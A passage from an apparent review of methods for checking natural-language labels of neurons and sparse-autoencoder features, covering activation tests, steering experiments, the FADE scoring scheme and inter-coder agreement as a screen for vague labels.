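*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) is an early test of both claims. It examined 300 GPT-4 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The neurons fired on 64% of the test sentences that fitted their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the sentences on which the neurons fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Coders who had seen examples with only a few of the days would have had no reason to doubt that label.

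To test the second claim, the researchers used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the activations of some neurons with their values for a different year, then checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except on tasks with numbers. Neurons whose activations correlated with the concept did far better, so choosing neurons by label had missed more useful ones. But no single neuron changed the answer in any task, so part of the failure may come from treating neurons as separate units.

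Later work on SAE features also finds a gap between when a feature fires and what it does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a feature's label and three sets of texts, one written while that feature was amplified and two written while other features were. The model had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of Gemma features, it chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on activating examples and 57% of the time with labels based on the words each feature promotes. The labels based on activating examples usually better predicted which texts would activate a feature.

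Amplifying a feature can reduce the behaviour its label names. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added different multiples of the feature's direction to the model's activations and asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?"

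| Multiple of the feature's direction | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying the feature should have kept disclaimers common. Instead, at +500 the model often wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 answers at that setting were free of heavy repetition, so some of the change was damage to the model.

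The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is cleaner. When the researchers steered against a similar feature, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. Nearly 90% of the answers were still fluent. The effect may be unusual, because a planned search through 50 Qwen features found no other case in which the model switched to a different coherent style.

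Steering can't settle whether a label is correct either. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of Anthropic's experiments on Llama 3.1 and could steer the model, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also found it hard to tell features on similar themes apart. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes checking how consistent a feature's effects are across contexts. A label that fails one steering test may be wrong, or the researchers may have chosen an unsuitable strength.

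### Telling a bad label from a bad feature

When a label does badly, the explainer may have described a clear feature poorly, or the feature may have no clear description. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores to distinguish these cases.

- Clarity: a model writes texts that fit the label, and the score measures how reliably they activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.
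- Responsiveness: a model rates whether existing texts express the concept, and the score measures how reliably those that do activate the feature more strongly than those that don't.
- Purity: this is the score that van der Ben and colleagues also used, and it drops when other concepts activate the feature strongly.
- Faithfulness: researchers change the feature's activation and measure how much more often the model writes about the concept.

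For clarity and responsiveness, let *p* be the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more than one without it. The score is |2p − 1|, which is 0 when the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap. Faithfulness is

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

where R_0 is the share of texts that express the concept when the feature is switched off, and R_max is the highest share at any steering strength. If steering raised the share from 5% to 24%, faithfulness would be 0.20.

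The combination of scores helps to locate the fault:

| Case | Scores | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Label "belt", but the feature fires on the idiom "under someone's belt" | low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | the label is too general |
| The feature fires strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words | low clarity and purity | the feature |
| The label names only the main concept of a polysemantic feature | low purity | the feature has several meanings |
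| The label is much broader than the concept | low responsiveness and purity | the label |

Coders could easily agree on "belt", since the word appears in every activating example. The clarity test catches the error because a model given the label will write about leather belts, which don't activate the feature. The test could also expose many colliding labels, if the generated texts lack the context each feature needs. But the last two rows of the table can look alike, so someone still has to read the examples.

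Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 neurons and 1,000 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B. With their own labels, clarity averaged 0.67 for neurons and 0.57 for SAE features, while purity was 0.61 for neurons and 0.69 for SAE features. The SAE features were apparently cleaner but harder to describe precisely. Clarity was only 0.46 for an SAE with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000, perhaps because the explainer had to describe finer distinctions.

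Faithfulness was about 0.01 for neurons and 0.17 for SAE features, so a reader could use few of the labels to predict what the model would do if someone amplified the unit. The score doesn't count cases in which a unit suppresses a concept, and the researchers didn't check whether the steered texts still made sense.

### Agreement as a first screen

The case for measuring agreement anyway is that nobody can rely on a label that different readers understand differently. Suppose two coders use the same label to predict which texts activate a feature. Each text either does or does not, so whenever the coders disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they agree on a share p_o of the texts, their average accuracy can be at most

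$$p_o + \frac{1 - p_o}{2} = \frac{1 + p_o}{2}$$

When coders agree 60% of the time, their average accuracy can't exceed 80%. But coders who agree perfectly can have any accuracy from 0% to 100%, so reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. Low agreement is enough to reject a label as it stands, while high agreement only means that the label is worth testing further.

Vague wording is a common reason for rejection. In the 2023 study, more than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contained the phrase "related to". One label was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. People would need to agree on which texts the label described before steering the neuron was worth the effort.

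The tests of validity also depend on how a rater interprets the label. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's ratings of texts with GPT-4o's and found that the two matched 89% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because GPT-4o rated about 85% of the texts as not expressing the concept at all. When GPT-4o rated the concept as partly expressed, GPT-4o mini agreed only 45% of the time. FADE discards ratings in that middle category, but the two models often disagree about which texts belong there.

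Screening labels by agreement costs little when the second coder is a language model, but that model may share the first one's mistakes. Human coders cost much more than an automatic detection test, so it makes sense to run the automatic tests first and have people code only the labels that pass. A single automatic score is still a weak filter, because it can change when researchers sample different examples.

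The argument is much weaker when coders write their own labels, because two different labels can both be true. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels based on activating examples with labels based on promoted words for 100 SAE features, using only labels that had passed both their input and output tests:

| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
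| The output label is a more general version | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Two different labels can complement each other. Another feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". If one coder had written "business competition" and the other "war", a rule that required matching labels would have rejected both. Across the 100 features, that rule would have rejected 59 pairs of labels that had passed the tests.

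Some of those labels may have passed by luck, since guessing is right a third of the time on the output test. One of the unrelated pairs includes the label "Mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events, particularly in various contexts", which is vague enough to fit many texts. Still, a codebook can prevent much of the false disagreement if it has separate questions for what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, and if labels are compared only within each question.

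Coders who answer the same question can write different labels that are both true, for example because one label is more detailed or because each describes a different thing that a polysemantic unit responds to. When coders write different labels, researchers therefore have reason to test both. If coders are given a label and disagree about which texts fit it, that is a reason to rewrite the label.
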